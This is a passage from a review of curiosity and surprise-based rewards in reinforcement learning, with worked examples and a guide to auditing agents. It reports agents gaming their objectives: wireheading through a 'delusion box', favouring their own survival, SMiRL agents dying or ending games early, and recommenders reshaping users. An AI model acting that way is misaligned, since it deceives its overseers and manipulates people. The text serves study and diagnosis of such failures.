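| Aleatoric subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

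Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the six other methods explored more without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over the disagreement method was also well within the variation between its own five runs. The evidence from Atari games is stronger. LPM came first in four of six games, and noise lowered its score in *Space Invaders* by only 3.9%, while the method that had been best there without noise lost its entire score.

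Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but these results do not guarantee that the observation with the higher reward is the more informative one. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere.

Any reward for recent improvement has two further weaknesses. Some subjects require a lot of data before the model's predictions start to improve, and the agent may leave them too early because it gets no reward until then. And if the network forgets one room while training on another, the agent can be rewarded again for relearning the first.

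### Predicting where the error will settle

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader measure of progress, which is how much each update reduces the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Retesting the whole history after every step would take too long, but the sum simplifies. Suppose the error on one observation goes from 7 to 4 to 1 to 0.5. The improvements are 3, 3 and 0.5, which add up to 6.5, or the first error minus the last. If the agent does not discount later rewards, the total for the whole history therefore comes down to one payment per step:

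reward = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error that the world model makes just after each update. A single error is a poor estimate of the final error, as the frame of static showed, but the critic averages over many visits and similar places. For the television, its estimate should settle near 7.07, so the reward should be about zero.

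The test used a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half has its own fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and each cell in the right half shows new random pixels on every visit. The agent starts in the right half, next to the border. One comparison method, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent when a network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed random network for the same input, so the reward measures how unfamiliar the input is. The table gives the average error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

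| Reward | Final error | Late training spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Critic (neural network) | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic (lookup table) | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
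| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The prediction-error agent ended up with a model no better than an untrained one. One-step learning progress did worse than a random walk, which does well on this grid because there are no walls. RND worked when its input was the cell's position but failed when it was the pixels, because every random picture was new.

Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the errors. The agent with a bonus for rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random walker but finished with more than twice the error. The lookup-table critic spent less than a third of its time there and still came close to the best result.

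Bhaskara and Wang have so far tried the method only in this small test, where every cell was either fully learnable or fully random. They did not compare it with LPM, so it is unclear which works better. The critic's estimate includes any error that the network is too weak to remove. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an advantage because the agent doesn't waste time on what it cannot learn, but the agent may also abandon places that a better model could learn.

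The critic's underestimates of noise are also easier to correct than its overestimates. When it underestimates the noise in a place, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the extra visits correct the estimate. An overestimate can last because the agent has no reason to go back. In the grid test, 30% of the agent's moves were random, which would have helped to limit this problem.

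### Remembering surprises, or pursuing a goal

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, still use prediction error but reward the agent only for unfamiliar kinds of error. They store the differences between predictions and observations, and use a network to reconstruct each new difference. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error. They conjecture that the network can learn to copy static from its input to its output, so that static soon earns the agent little reward.

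In the maze, the agent carries the television with it and can watch white noise at any time. Adding this memory to RND raised its average return by about 25%, to 0.9, slightly more than the 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. The other curious agents did worse than the agent with no bonus. The method still depends on the noise being easy for the network to copy, and a rare kind of surprise would earn a bonus even if the agent could learn nothing from it.

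An agent can also explore without any curiosity bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that receives a single goal state and no reward. The agent heads for places that its network represents as similar to the goal. When it visits a place and doesn't find the goal, training makes the network represent that place as less similar, and the agent moves on.

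One experiment compared a goal-seeking agent with a curious agent, which received a reward for reaching the goal plus an RND bonus. Both had to cross a maze of four rooms, and in the noisy version one room added a random number to the agent's observation at every step. The noise reduced the goal-seeking agent's success rate by about 8%, from 98%, and the curious agent's by about 11%, from 90%. The difference was small, but the curious agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal.

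The curious agent also visited 91% of all possible states, compared with 36% for the goal-seeking agent. But most of what it covered was noise, because the random number had increased the number of states from 121 to 371.

In another version, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agents an extra direction of movement that they fully controlled but did not need. The curious agent covered 65% of that space and the goal-seeking agent 40%. Filtering out noise would not have helped, because everything in the extra direction was learnable but irrelevant. The goal-seeking agent avoids some of this waste, but only if the designer can specify the goal. In a simplified version with an unreachable goal, the goal-seeking agent explored the whole maze and then wandered at random.

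### Planting a television

A reviewer can run the same experiment on any agent that acts in a simulator by adding one source that changes at random by itself and another that changes only when the agent acts. The second is needed because action-based features may filter out the first but still leave the agent distracted by the second. There should be many random images, since Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that RND gets trapped mainly when there are many new things to see. A third object with complicated but fixed content serves as a control.

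The reviewer then logs how much time the agent spends at each object, early and late in training, and repeats the run with the intrinsic reward switched off. Some early interest in the random sources is normal, because the agent needs data to recognise noise. Extra time there is a warning sign if it persists late in training and disappears when the intrinsic reward is off. If a larger network or a fuller view also makes it disappear, the source was probably learnable and the model was too weak. Coverage figures should count the places the agent has been, because a count of distinct observations also rises when the agent watches static.

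Next, the reviewer repeatedly brings the agent back to each object and plots the intrinsic reward. The reward should start high at the control and fall as the model learns, and it should also fall towards zero at the random sources. The reviewer plots the raw reward because rescaling can hide this decline, as it does in VIME. Burda and colleagues also rescale their rewards, as do Bhaskara and Wang.

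An agent's reward can fade without the agent having learned anything. A bonus for rarely visited places fades with every visit, and a critic's reward fades wherever the network can't improve any further. The reviewer should also track the model's error on the control. If the reward has gone but the error is still high, the agent has lost its incentive to explore something it hasn't learned.

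## What agents do when certainty itself is rewarded

An agent rewarded for predictable observations has no reason to watch a noisy television, and in the four-option example it settled harmlessly at the lamp. An agent with more influence over its surroundings could do damage, for instance by putting a lid on the urn or changing its contents.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what four ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. Each agent starts with a prior over all the computer programs that could be its environment, discards those that contradict what it has observed, and plans with the rest. No real computer could run such an agent, but the idealisation is meant to show how an agent would pursue an objective if nothing limited its intelligence.

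The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's inputs. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a small program for the box. This program turns the world's true output into what the agent observes, and at first it passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau use the box to stand for anything that would give a capable agent control over its inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

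| Agent | What earns it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in each observation | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Displays those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicted correctly | Displays a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

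The reinforcement-learning agent switches to the box no later than when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is half the maximum reward, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so it uses the box when faking the right observations is quicker than bringing them about. The reinforcement-learning agent can still observe the world because it only has to overwrite its reward. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer observe the world, and the same happens to the prediction-seeking agent.

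Suppose a prediction-seeking agent already knows that it has a box it can program to show a black screen. Behind the box are three lights, each permanently on or off, and the agent considers all eight arrangements equally likely. It can look at one light per step. If it looks at the lights, it can expect to get 1.5 of its first three predictions right. If it uses the black screen, it gets all three right. After three looks it could predict the lights perfectly too, but it would then score no better than with the black screen, and it would already be an expected 1.5 points behind.

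The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is minus the total prior probability of the environments it has not ruled out. This agent can never learn anything from the box except that it has one. All eight arrangements would produce the same black screen, so seeing the screen rules out none of them and leaves the utility at −1. Looking at the lights rules out all but one arrangement and raises the utility to −1/8.

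The prediction-seeking agent stops learning as soon as it can guarantee being right, which can happen before it knows much about its world. Such a predictor makes roughly −log₂(w) errors before it has learned an environment with a prior probability of w. If all the environments with a box had a combined prior probability of one in 16, and the true environment had one in a million, the agent would need about four errors to work out that it had a box and about 20 to learn the world behind it.

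Most of this is informal argument rather than theorem, and Ring and Orseau label it as such. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is about a version that already knows the true environment when it plans, though they expect the learning version to end up behaving similarly. Their environments are also deterministic. The knowledge-seeking agent's reward is close to the Square agent's, and noise can trap the Square agent, so a box that could display truly random static might trap the knowledge-seeking agent after all.

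In the second half of the paper, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box collects the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only purpose is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case with only one possible replacement program. The prediction-seeking agent faces a conflict because it needs information to avoid danger, but gathering information causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but it gains nothing from survival alone.

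Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their argument supports the narrower claim that such an agent has little reason to deceive itself. The agent also has no reason to do anyone else's task, or to avoid investigating what people would rather it left alone.

### The dark-room problem

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem in living things. Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that organisms persist by keeping their long-run surprise low. Surprise here means the negative log probability of an observation, and free energy is an upper bound on it that is easier to compute. The usual objection is that an organism could minimise surprise by finding a dark room and staying there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith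 repeating this objection and tries to answer it.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the model doing the predicting. *Exploration, Novelty, Surprise, and Free Energy Minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the entropy of an organism's states taken by themselves, which a dark room does minimise, from the long-run surprise of those states under the organism's own model. That model includes inherited and learned expectations, such as not being dehydrated. If it gives darkness and thirst a probability of 1%, every moment of them carries 6.6 bits of surprise, however little the room changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark, so the same room could suit it.

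The reply depends on the organism's expectations staying fixed despite experience. If the organism learned them only from its recent experience, then after a thousand hours in the dark it would expect darkness, and staying there would cause it almost no surprise. An expectation of water that persists however thirsty the organism gets functions as a goal, even though the theory writes it as a probability. Evolution has given animals such expectations, but someone building a surprise-minimising machine has to supply them. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) similarly argue in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that, without preferences, an agent that minimises the entropy of the states it visits drifts towards inactivity.

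### Expected free energy

Active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, has the agent choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In a form that covers learning, this has three terms:

expected free energy = − average log p̃(o) − information gain about hidden states − information gain about parameters

The first term encodes the agent's preferences. The designer writes them as a distribution p̃ over observations o that gives desired observations higher probability, and the term is the agent's expected surprise under that distribution. The other two terms are expected information gains, one about the current state of the world and one about the parameters of the agent's world model, such as the odds of the bent coin. These two terms have minus signs, so the agent seeks information when it minimises the total.

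Like BALD, the parameter term can reward learning facts that no useful prediction depends on. The agent also learns nothing about its goal from this term, because the designer has fixed the preferences.

Suppose the designer gives the lit lamp a desired probability of 0.4, and gives red and green from the lever 0.3 each. The lamp has an expected surprise of 1.32 bits and gives the agent no information, so its expected free energy is 1.32. The lever has an expected surprise of 1.74 bits, but the first pull reveals its colour, which is one bit of information about a hidden state, so its expected free energy is 0.74. The agent therefore pulls the lever first. Further pulls would give no new information, so the lever's expected free energy rises to 1.74 and the agent chooses the lamp from then on.

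In many accounts of active inference, this curiosity follows from the free energy principle, because an organism that has to keep its free energy low must also plan to keep it low in future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked the derivation and found that the conclusion doesn't follow. They took the expression for present free energy, applied it to a future moment, and averaged over the observations the agent might make. This gives an upper limit on expected surprise, just as free energy is an upper limit on present surprise. But it includes the information gain about hidden states as a positive term, so an agent that minimises it explores as little as possible. In the example, if the agent's inference is exact, this quantity is 1.74 for the lever and 1.32 for the lamp, so the agent never pulls the lever.

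Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives exactly the expected free energy (without the parameter term, which the paper doesn't consider). So one way to get the exploration is for the theorist to add it. Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy, and they leave open whether a derivation might succeed in continuous time, or with a model that links successive steps and includes learning. They also propose an alternative that measures how far the predicted future diverges from the desired one. This alternative keeps the information gain but adds a preference for observations that stay uncertain even when the agent knows the hidden state, as observations of the screen do.

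A reviewer therefore can't predict much about an agent's behaviour from the label "free-energy minimising". They also need to know the sign of the information term, which determines whether the agent explores, and the agent's preferences, which determine whether it stays in the dark room.

### Surprise minimisation in games

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built a surprise-minimising agent with no preferences at all. At the start of each episode, the software empties its record of past states. After each action, it scores the new state with a simple probability model of the states recorded so far:

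reward = log p(new state)

The agent then adds the new state to the record and refits the model. In the game *Tetris*, the model stores how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty lowers the agent's reward by 0.15 bits, and finding it full lowers it by 3.3 bits. The agent's policy also receives the model's parameters, so it can learn to act now in ways that make later states more familiar.

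This agent is rewarded for familiar states, which are not quite the same as predictable ones. A light that alternates between on and off at every step would reduce its reward by about one bit each time, although a model that remembered the previous step could predict the light perfectly.

Berseth and colleagues argue that keeping life familiar takes skill in the real world, because disruptive things happen whether or not the agent acts. In *Tetris*, blocks pile up unless the player clears them. The SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly, matching an agent penalized for losing. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles and got worse at the game. In the shooting game *Doom*, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots trained the same way learned to brace themselves at a cliff edge and to keep their balance on a pedestal while objects flew at them.

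The agent can also accept surprise now to avoid it later. In a haunted-house maze, ghostlike enemies chased the agent, and it could escape to a safe room only through doors whose positions changed between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. When it also received a bonus for reaching rarely visited places, it learned to search for the doors, and so experienced more surprise early in the episode and much less afterwards.

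Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. SMiRL reduced this entropy from 17.1 under random play to 5.2 in *Tetris*, but only from 180.0 to 177.1 in the Atari game *Berzerk*. They therefore expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

An appendix to the paper describes how the agents behaved before the researchers changed the games. In *Doom*, the agent learned to die as soon as possible because each death returned it to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make it invulnerable. In *Tetris*, the agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower to end the game, so the researchers made the board reset and the episode continue after a loss. The good results in these two games depended on removing an easier way to avoid surprise. The robot results depended less on such changes,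 since surprise minimisation still reduced falls at the cliff and on the pedestal when episodes had a fixed length.

The designer can also put data in the agent's record in advance. When Berseth and colleagues started the record with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its *Tetris* blocks to match. The pictures acted as a prior expectation, like those Friston, Thornton and Clark relied on in their reply, but the agent's own experience gradually dilutes them.

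Later researchers observed the dark-room problem where Berseth and colleagues had predicted it. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a surprise-minimising agent in a static maze stood still. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), rooms were either empty or full of flashing lights, and the SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

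Two studies got conflicting results for SMiRL in *Freeway*, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. SMiRL scored zero in Hugessen and colleagues' test, but Fickinger and colleagues found that it did better in *Freeway* than in any other game they tried. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

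Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose its objective. At the start of each episode, a separate program picks whether to reward surprise or familiarity. At the end it receives a score:

score = |entropy of the agent's states − entropy under random play| / entropy under random play

If random play has an entropy of 100, and seeking surprise raises it to 150 while avoiding surprise lowers it to 90, then seeking scores 0.5 and avoiding scores 0.1. The program therefore increasingly chooses to seek surprise. The idea is that a large difference from random play shows that the agent is in control.

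The switching agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in *Tetris*, where it survived. In a game about catching butterflies that fly around at random, a surprise-minimising agent catches them because that removes a source of variation. The switching agent did the same on a large map and caught more than half of them. On a small map, random play already caught most of the butterflies, so the agent could differ from it just as much by avoiding them, and it learned to do so. The score measures how much the agent can change its surroundings, which may have nothing to do with whether the change is useful.

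Fickinger and colleagues instead had two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy earns reward for familiar observations, and the Explore policy earns the negative of whatever Control earns on its next turn. Explore gains little by stopping in front of a television if Control can walk away from it. Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as a state with the least random observations, and prove that Explore will reach the neighbourhood of every state if a dark room is always the right number of steps away. In their experiments, the combined agent visited every room during training, and it scored highest in three of four Atari games.

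During training, Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to take the body back to the noisy room, and Control then learned to lock the door. Catching the butterflies and locking the door both made the agent's observations more familiar by changing the environment for everyone in it. This looks like skill in a game, but in other settings the source of the surprise could be a person.

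### Making people predictable

Sometimes steadier behaviour is the goal. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small SMiRL bonus to the reward of an agent that manages energy demand. In simulation, energy use was more consistent than with the energy reward alone, and a grid operator might well want that consistency.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommendation algorithms can make people more predictable without anyone having asked for it. An algorithm that maximises clicks can learn what a user likes, but it can also change her preferences so that her clicks are easier to predict. Suppose a reader prefers sport on 60% of days and politics on the rest, and clicks only if the day's recommendation matches. Always recommending sport gets a click on 60% of days. If months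 of recommendations shift her to 90% sport, the same strategy gets a click on 90% of days. Shifting her to 90% politics and always recommending politics would work equally well, because the click rate depends only on how strong her preference is. Either shift lowers the entropy of her daily preference from 0.97 bits to 0.47.

The mechanism requires that recommendations change people and that training credit the algorithm for clicks that come after the change. Training that optimises only the next click does not reward the algorithm for changing anyone, though the algorithm may do so by accident.

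Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the second requirement in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using simulated users whose interests and loyalty depended on what the recommender showed them. When they added an outer training loop that selected recommenders by their performance over time, some recommenders improved their predictions by changing their users. They reduced this incentive by moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused.

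Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied a related incentive, to make users easier to satisfy, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-run engagement shifted users' preferences. The researchers limited these shifts, while still allowing engagement, by penalizing recommenders for moving preferences away from how they would have developed naturally.

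In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change people, so the results show that an algorithm can exploit such a rule but not how strongly real users respond. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, varied the recommendations on a video site built to resemble YouTube and found only limited effects on political opinions. This is evidence against a large, quick effect on opinions. But Russell's claim is about slower changes, and a person's clicks can become more predictable while her opinions stay the same. The evidence does not show whether commercial recommenders make their users more predictable. A direct test would follow comparable groups of users on different recommenders for months and measure how well an independent model predicts each group's choices.

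### Telling learning from manufactured certainty

Suppose an agent's prediction error has fallen from 40% to 10% over a year. A reviewer who has kept the original model and the original data can run two comparisons. If the new model beats the old one on the old data, it has learned something. If the old model, with no further training, is more accurate on the new data than on the old, the new data are easier to predict. Both can be true. To find out whether the agent made the data easier or the world changed by itself, the reviewer needs a comparison environment that the agent did not touch.

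A narrow range of observations does not prove a fault, because a robot that keeps its balance on a pedestal also visits few states. A reviewer has to look at how the agent kept the range narrow.

| What the agent may have done | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered its own inputs | Its observations disagree with a sensor it cannot reach | Keep an independent record and compare the two |
| Withdrawn to somewhere quiet | It visits fewer places, and its error elsewhere stays high | Start it in the places it avoids and measure its error there |
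| Removed sources of variation | The environment varies less than it does under an idle or random agent | List what has gone missing, stopped moving or become locked |
| Ended episodes early | Episodes get shorter as the reward per step improves | Fix the episode length, or continue the episode after a failure |
| Made people more predictable | A frozen model predicts its users better each month | Compare them with similar people who use a different system |
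| Become overconfident, as a language model rewarded for its own confidence might | Confidence rises and accuracy does not | Score its predictions on new questions with known answers |

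## Limiting exploration that could do lasting harm

An agent that seeks information has a reason to leave the dark room, but it may do irreversible damage when it explores. Most designers add the information reward to a task reward, and the relative weight of the two determines how much the agent will risk to learn.

### What the agent will give up for a bit

In VIME, the agent will give up as much as η points of task reward for each bit it expects to learn, where η is the weight on information gain.

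In the urn example, drawing a single ball gave the agent 0.21 bits on average but did not improve its guess. Suppose the agent may draw one ball before guessing, but loses 0.01 points if it does. Without a bonus, it guesses immediately. If η is 0.1, the draw earns an average bonus of 0.021 points, which is more than the agent loses, so it draws a ball to get information that it can't use.

Now suppose the agent gives up no points to draw but faces a 0.1% chance of ruin, meaning it loses everything it would otherwise have earned. The agent takes this risk for a bonus of 0.021 points unless ruin would mean losing more than 21 points. The calculation leaves out damage to other people or their property unless the designer has included it in the reward.

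Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested a bonus of this kind on a machine with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, at ten points a pull. The agent also received ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. With entropy measured in bits, replacing one pull in ten with a different lever lowers the task reward by an average of one point per step but earns a bonus of 4.7. The agent found the right lever but kept leaving it to pull others. Lidayan and colleagues point out that designers have to balance such bonuses against both the size and the frequency of the task rewards.

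### How small risks add up

An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of ruin with each exploratory act has a 90% chance of surviving 100 acts but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

An agent can explore more cautiously as it learns, but it can avoid eventual ruin only if the risk of each exploratory act falls quickly enough. Suppose the risks are independent, and the first act has a 1/2 chance of causing ruin, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving n acts is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, or 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, so ruin is eventually certain. If each of these risks is squared, giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half. In general, ruin is certain if the risks add up to infinity. If their total is finite and no single risk is 100%, the agent has some chance of surviving forever.

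An agent that is certain to be ruined eventually can still survive for a very long time. If the risk of ruin from act number t is 0.1% divided by t, eventual ruin is certain, but the agent has a 98.6% chance of surviving its first million acts.

Reducing exploration quickly also limits what the agent can learn. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t makes, on average, about 7.5 exploratory moves in its first thousand steps and 14.4 in its first million, and it never stops exploring completely. With a probability of 1/t², it averages about 1.6 in total, however long it runs, and may never correct a mistaken belief about the options it has given up.

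### An agent that explores in proportion to what it can learn

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent that adjusts its exploration to what is left to learn. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, starts with a prior over every environment that a computer program could simulate. At each step it considers "expeditions", which are plans of m steps chosen to maximise expected information gain. It takes the next step of a given expedition with this probability:

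probability = the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

Here η scales the probability of exploring and is not added to the reward. The first term limits the probability of a one-step expedition to 1/2 and makes longer ones rarer, so the probabilities never add up to more than one. At every step, Inq also decides at random whether to continue an expedition it began earlier. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected task reward.

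In the four-option example with η at 0.1, the lever offers one bit, so Inq has a 10% chance at each step of pulling it as a one-step expedition. Once Inq has learned the lever's colour, the best remaining source of information is the bent coin, which offers 0.19 bits, so the chance of exploring falls to 1.9%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment its expected future reward approaches, with probability one, the best possible. The proof assumes the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If its chance of exploring kept rising above some fixed level, it would eventually gain more than that amount of information, so the chance must fall to zero. Before this proof, nobody knew whether any agent could achieve strong asymptotic optimality,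 though Lattimore and Hutter had shown that an agent that never acts at random could not.

### Why trying everything ends badly

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what this guarantee means in a dangerous environment. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. The paper drops that assumption and allows for traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects.

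Asymptotic optimality doesn't protect an agent from traps, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once an agent is in a trap where every policy earns nothing, anything it does counts as optimal.

Rewards lie between zero and one, and the theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either make it happen or reach a point after which it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated".

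Suppose the agent has pressed an unmarked button ten times and nothing has happened. Its observations are consistent with a world in which the eleventh press brings maximal reward forever. A computer program could simulate that world, so the guarantee has to hold there too. An agent that never pressed the button again would fall short of the best possible reward in that world, so it has to press again. If nothing happens, the same argument applies to the twelfth press and every later one. The argument requires the No Heaven assumption because an agent already receiving nearly maximal reward would lose almost nothing by leaving the button alone.

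The argument covers any finite sequence of actions that a program could prescribe, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one such sequence has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the survival arithmetic above applies with no limit on the number of attempts, so the agent can survive indefinitely only if the opportunity stops coming up.

A weaker guarantee, which requires optimal performance only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result. Cohen and colleagues report that the theorems apply to Inq, BayesExp and an agent that acts for a while on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, and that they hold for these three without the No Heaven assumption. The event in the proof can be the agent's own destruction or any harm to people or property that would show up in the agent's observations.

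### What the theorem does not show

The theorem has no timescale, so an agent might run safely for longer than anyone would use it. It also applies only to agents guaranteed to do well in every computable environment. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its prior, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe one always gives half a point. The risky one gives nothing until some unknown time and one point from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%), trying the risky action at the start and then playing safe if it fails is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a point falls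 to one in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even though the risky action might give twice the reward of the safe one.

In a forum discussion of the result, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter asked why not simply use Bayes-optimal agents. One of the paper's authors replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, so nothing ensures that it strikes the right balance between learning and safety.

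Another commenter objected that a real agent does not need to prepare for a world where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The author agreed that one can be fairly sure they won't, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection limits the theorem's practical relevance, because the proof relies on worlds where the next press of a button changes everything. A designer who can rule those worlds out does not need an agent that tries everything forever, but has to be right about which worlds to rule out.

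### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or an existing system that people trust. Their agent, Mentee, keeps one set of probabilities about the environment and another about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor took over for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

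Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. They tested it in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave any agent that entered it a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, the hypothesis-sampling agent and its own mentor, and handed over control for about 6.7% of its steps. The other three agents, which directed their own exploration, kept exploring until they fell into traps.

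This mentor had perfect knowledge of the danger, which few human mentors have. Mentee also has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own, because a wrong generalisation could lead it into a trap while it pursues reward. If the mentor never visits a region, Mentee may never learn what is there.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions, which would interfere less with its work. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognise every danger in time. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent begins that sequence.

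### Restricting what the agent may try

A constrained agent explores on its own, but only through actions that pass a safety test. It might maximise information gain subject to a limit on the estimated chance of harm. Cohen and colleagues list earlier methods that allow an action only if the agent can probably return to its current state afterwards, or only if the action probably leads to states similar to ones the agent has already seen. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor take that action there. This works when there are finitely many states and the agent can fully observe them, but not when situations never repeat.

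The limit on risk has to cover the agent's whole working life. To keep the total risk over 1,000 actions to 1%, the designer has to limit the risk of each action to about 0.001%. Showing by trial alone that a type of action is that safe, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 trials without an accident. In practice, the agent has to estimate the risk from its model, which is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent has most to learn. A strict limit therefore rules out many harmless actions that the agent doesn't yet understand.

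### Bonuses that cancel out

Lidayan and colleagues deal with a different cost, the task reward that an agent loses by chasing its bonus. Their method treats everything the agent has experienced so far as part of its current state. The designer chooses a score φ, called a potential, for each possible history, and the software pays:

bonus = γ × new potential − old potential

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the agent has tried five. If it pulls a familiar lever, the bonus is 0.9 × 5 − 5, or −0.5. If it pulls a new one, the bonus is 0.9 × 6 − 5, or 0.4, which is 0.9 higher. But once it has tried six levers, each later pull of a familiar lever has a bonus of −0.6 instead of −0.5. That extra loss of 0.1 per step, discounted and added up forever, comes to exactly 0.9 and cancels the gain.

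An agent that plans perfectly therefore gains nothing overall from the bonus. Ordinary learning algorithms don't plan that well, so the immediate bonus still encourages them to explore. On the machine with 100 levers, an agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it, and still ended up pulling the right lever at every step.

A similar change worked for the underpowered car. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and the bonus. They then used the car's greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, as the potential, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

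They prove two results about such bonuses. In meta-learning, where an outer program trains agents to learn well across many tasks, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged if and only if it has this form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus eventually stops affecting which policy is best if the potential has an upper limit and never falls.

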